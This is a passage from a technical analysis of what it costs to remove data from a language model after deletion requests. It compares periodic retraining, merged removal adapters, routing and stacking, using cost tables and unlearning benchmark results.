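Storage costs very little by comparison. Amazon's standard list price in September 2026 was $0.023 per gigabyte per month, so a hundred 33.6 MB adapters cost about eight cents a month. Only large collections of full-size vectors become expensive. For example, 10,000 dense task vectors for a 7-billion-weight model cost about $3,200 a month.

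The examples below use a model with 7 billion weights and an H100 GPU at $5.19 an hour. They assume the GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second in training and 100 trillion in serving, so serving costs about $0.20 per million tokens. Based on the benchmark timings discussed below, making one removal adapter takes 15 minutes and costs $1.30.

| How the forget set entered the model | Tokens to repeat | Cost of one retraining | Requests per retraining at which it costs no more than separate adapters |
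|---|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning run | 100 million | $15 | 12 |
| Long run on a company's own documents | 10 billion | $1,500 | 1,200 |
| Pre-training | 10 trillion | $1.5 million | 1.2 million |

The last column is $R/u$, and assumes that the developer merges the adapters, so that they add nothing to inference.

### A fine-tuned model with rare requests

Suppose a company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of customer records and receives three deletion requests a year. Retraining after each request costs a total of $45 a year, while three merged adapters cost about $4. The company should still retrain, because the $41 saved is probably less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time, and testing an approximate removal takes more than an hour.

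Leaving an adapter unmerged could cost more than retraining. If the model serves 10 million tokens a day, serving it costs $730 a year. An adapter that adds 0.78% to that costs about $6 a year, but one that adds 42% costs $307, as much as 20 retrainings.

Preparing for exact subtraction isn't worthwhile for this company either. On Stack Overflow data, training separately, as Kuo and colleagues did, starts to take fewer steps than repeated joint training only at the twelfth deletion, which the company would reach in its fourth year.

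The result depends mainly on where the data entered the model. If the customer's records were also in the pre-training data, the developer has to repeat pre-training too, which raises the cost from $15 to $1.5 million. If another company pre-trained the model, the developer usually can't repeat that run at all. A merged edit is then the only practical way to change the weights, and the developer has to accept that the removal is approximate. The same applies if the developer no longer has the fine-tuning data.

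### A busy service with hundreds of requests

Now suppose the model serves 10 billion tokens a day, which keeps about 16 H100s busy and costs $730,000 a year. Over the year, 300 requests arrive at an even rate, all for data used in pre-training. Making the 300 adapters takes 75 GPU-hours and costs $390, however the developer deploys them.

| Deployment | Extra inference | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
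| Merged once a month | None | $410 |
| Routed, with one small model choosing the adapter | 1.1% | $8,000 |
| Stacked, then combined into one full-size matrix when that is cheaper | 79% | $570,000 |
| Stacked as separate adapters | 117% | $850,000 |
| Routed, with a separate detector for each request | 402% | $2.9 million |

The merged total includes 1.3 hours of merging, charged at the GPU price although it runs on a CPU, and about $13 for storing the original model, the merged model and the adapters. Re-merging after every request would add only about $150.

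An average of 150 stacked adapters run at once, each adding 0.78% to compute. Switching to one full-size matrix at the 128th adapter caps the increase at 100%, but stacking still uses more than a third as much compute each year as a full retraining.

The routed system that needs less compute uses a single classifier with 150 million weights, and the other uses separate detectors like those in O3. Both figures assume that questions contain half of the tokens and that only 1% of questions need an adapter. They probably overstate the compute used for routing, because GPUs process a question more efficiently than they generate an answer, but correcting for this wouldn't close a gap of more than 300-fold. By the end of the year, the system with separate detectors has used about twice as much compute as retraining the model from scratch.

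Merging costs least, but it may reduce the model's quality. Routing adds about 1.1% to the serving bill. It is worth paying for if the merged model's mistakes would cost the company more than $8,000 a year in lost customers or repairs, provided the router reliably recognises the relevant questions and suppression is legally sufficient. For a service of this size, $8,000 a year is a small sum.

Traffic has the greatest effect on the cost of stacking. At 10 million tokens a day instead of 10 billion, separate stacking would add about $850 a year instead of $850,000, while the cost of merging wouldn't change. The developer could then reasonably choose separate stacking for its convenience.

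### What merging buys in the benchmark results

The cases above compare merging with other ways of deploying an adapter, but the developer could also use sequential unlearning.

Wang and colleagues measured how long one training pass takes for one request in *ICU-BENCH*. Multiplying this time by the number of passes each method uses gives the total for all 100 requests. The accuracy figures are for Qwen2-VL-7B on document questions about retained people. The original model answered 88.1% of these questions correctly. KL-Min is gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set.

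| Method | GPU-hours for 100 requests | Retained accuracy after 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.7 | Unusable |
| MANU | 7.9 | 25.2% |
| GA-Diff | 25 | 45.5% |
| KL-Min | 50 | Unusable |
| MMUnlearner | 66 | 42.7% |
| NPO | 69 | Unusable |
| MCU (merged GA-Diff adapters) | 25, plus merging on a CPU | 75.6% |

MCU saves nothing compared with sequential GA-Diff. Both take 15 minutes of training per request, or about $130 for all 100 at the AWS price. The timings in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* imply that re-merging after every request adds 3.4 hours in total, which costs less than $18 even at the GPU price. For this small extra cost, the developer retains 30 more points of accuracy. More training doesn't achieve the same result, since MMUnlearner uses more than twice as much GPU time as MCU and retains much less accuracy.

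Merged adapters save compute compared with retraining after every request. *ICU-BENCH* gives no retraining time, but its training settings allow a rough estimate. The original fine-tuning made six passes over data on 1,000 people. A GA-Diff pass takes 300 seconds. If it covers the seven people to forget and the whole retain set of 180 people, that is 1.6 seconds per person. At that rate, one retraining takes about 2.7 hours. Using the time for plain gradient ascent, 20 seconds for seven people, raises the estimate to 4.8 hours.

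Each retraining is shorter than the last because seven more people have left. A hundred retrainings would therefore take 173 to 308 GPU-hours, six to eleven times the roughly 28 that MCU would take, including merging.

But this saving disappears if the developer can wait and handle many requests with one retraining. After 100 requests, only 300 people remain, and one retraining on their data takes 0.8 to 1.4 hours. The developer could retrain 9 to 15 times over the whole sequence before using as much GPU time as the 100 adapters.

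Grouping requests also reduces the time needed to train adapters. About 280 of the 300 seconds in a GA-Diff pass go to processing retained people. One adapter for ten requests processes those people only once per pass, so each pass takes about 480 seconds and the whole adapter takes 24 minutes, compared with two and a half hours for ten separate adapters. This assumes that three passes are still enough for 70 people, which the developer would have to test.

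### Collecting requests for one periodic retraining

Suppose the same busy service was fine-tuned on 10 billion tokens of the company's own documents, and the 300 requests concern only those documents. Retraining costs $1,500, so doing it after every request would cost about $450,000 a year.

Requests can be grouped because the GDPR allows a month to act on each one. A run every three weeks, or about 17 a year, costs $26,000 a year, whether there are 300 requests or 3,000. Each run needs 292 GPU-hours, or about 18 hours on 16 GPUs, which leaves time to test the new model before the oldest request is a month old.

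Using only merged adapters would cost far less, about $410. For the extra $25,600, or 3.5% of the serving bill, the company can exactly remove everything that fine-tuning added, avoid the gradual loss of quality from repeated edits, and delete the adapters after each run. That seems worth paying for personal data.

Splitting the data between several models would make each retraining smaller. Kuo and colleagues split people into random groups and trained one model on each group's data. Removal still took several times as much compute as subtraction, and accuracy fell.

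If the company wants to suppress the data while people wait, it can use temporary adapters. Suppose it stacks them and discards them at each retraining. With $a$ requests a month, a monthly serving bill of $B$ and $\tau$ months between retrainings, the average monthly cost is

$$\frac{R}{\tau} + \frac{f_1\,a\,B\,\tau}{2}$$

The first term falls as the interval gets longer, and the second rises because more adapters pile up. The total is lowest at

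$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{f_1\,a\,B}}$$

Here $R$ is $1,500, $a$ is 25, $B$ is $61,000 and $f_1$ is 0.78%, so the best interval is about 15 days. The yearly cost is $72,000, half for retraining and half for extra inference. If the company merges the temporary adapters instead, it avoids the extra inference cost and can go back to retraining every three weeks, for about $26,000 a year.

Because of the square root, errors change the best interval fairly little. If retraining costs four times as much as expected, the interval only doubles. The cost of periodic retraining depends mostly on $D$. If each run uses 100 million tokens, 17 retrainings cost about $260 a year, which is less than the 300 adapters cost. With pre-training data, the same 17 retrainings would cost $26 million.

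Many companies train a new model every year or so anyway, though none would repeat pre-training every three weeks to process deletions. Leaving the forget sets out of the new model's training data takes little work beyond finding and filtering the documents. Edits to the current model then have to last only until the new one replaces it, which limits both the extra inference compute and the number of adapters that can interfere with one another.

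### Choosing a method

| Situation | Usually the best choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The data entered in a short fine-tuning run | Retrain, grouping requests if there are many | The developer no longer has the data, or the data was also in pre-training |
| The data was in pre-training, and the removal applies to everyone | Merge an edit and leave the data out of the next model | The merged model fails the tests on similar retained data |
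| A hosted service needs to suppress easily recognised subjects | Route queries with one shared router | The router misses too many questions, or the law requires the weights to change |
| Many deletions are certain, and each needs an immediate exact answer | Train in separate parts and subtract | Requests can wait for a shared retraining |
| A removal is disputed or on trial | Keep one adapter unmerged for a limited time | Traffic approaches the break-even of $3D/f$ tokens |
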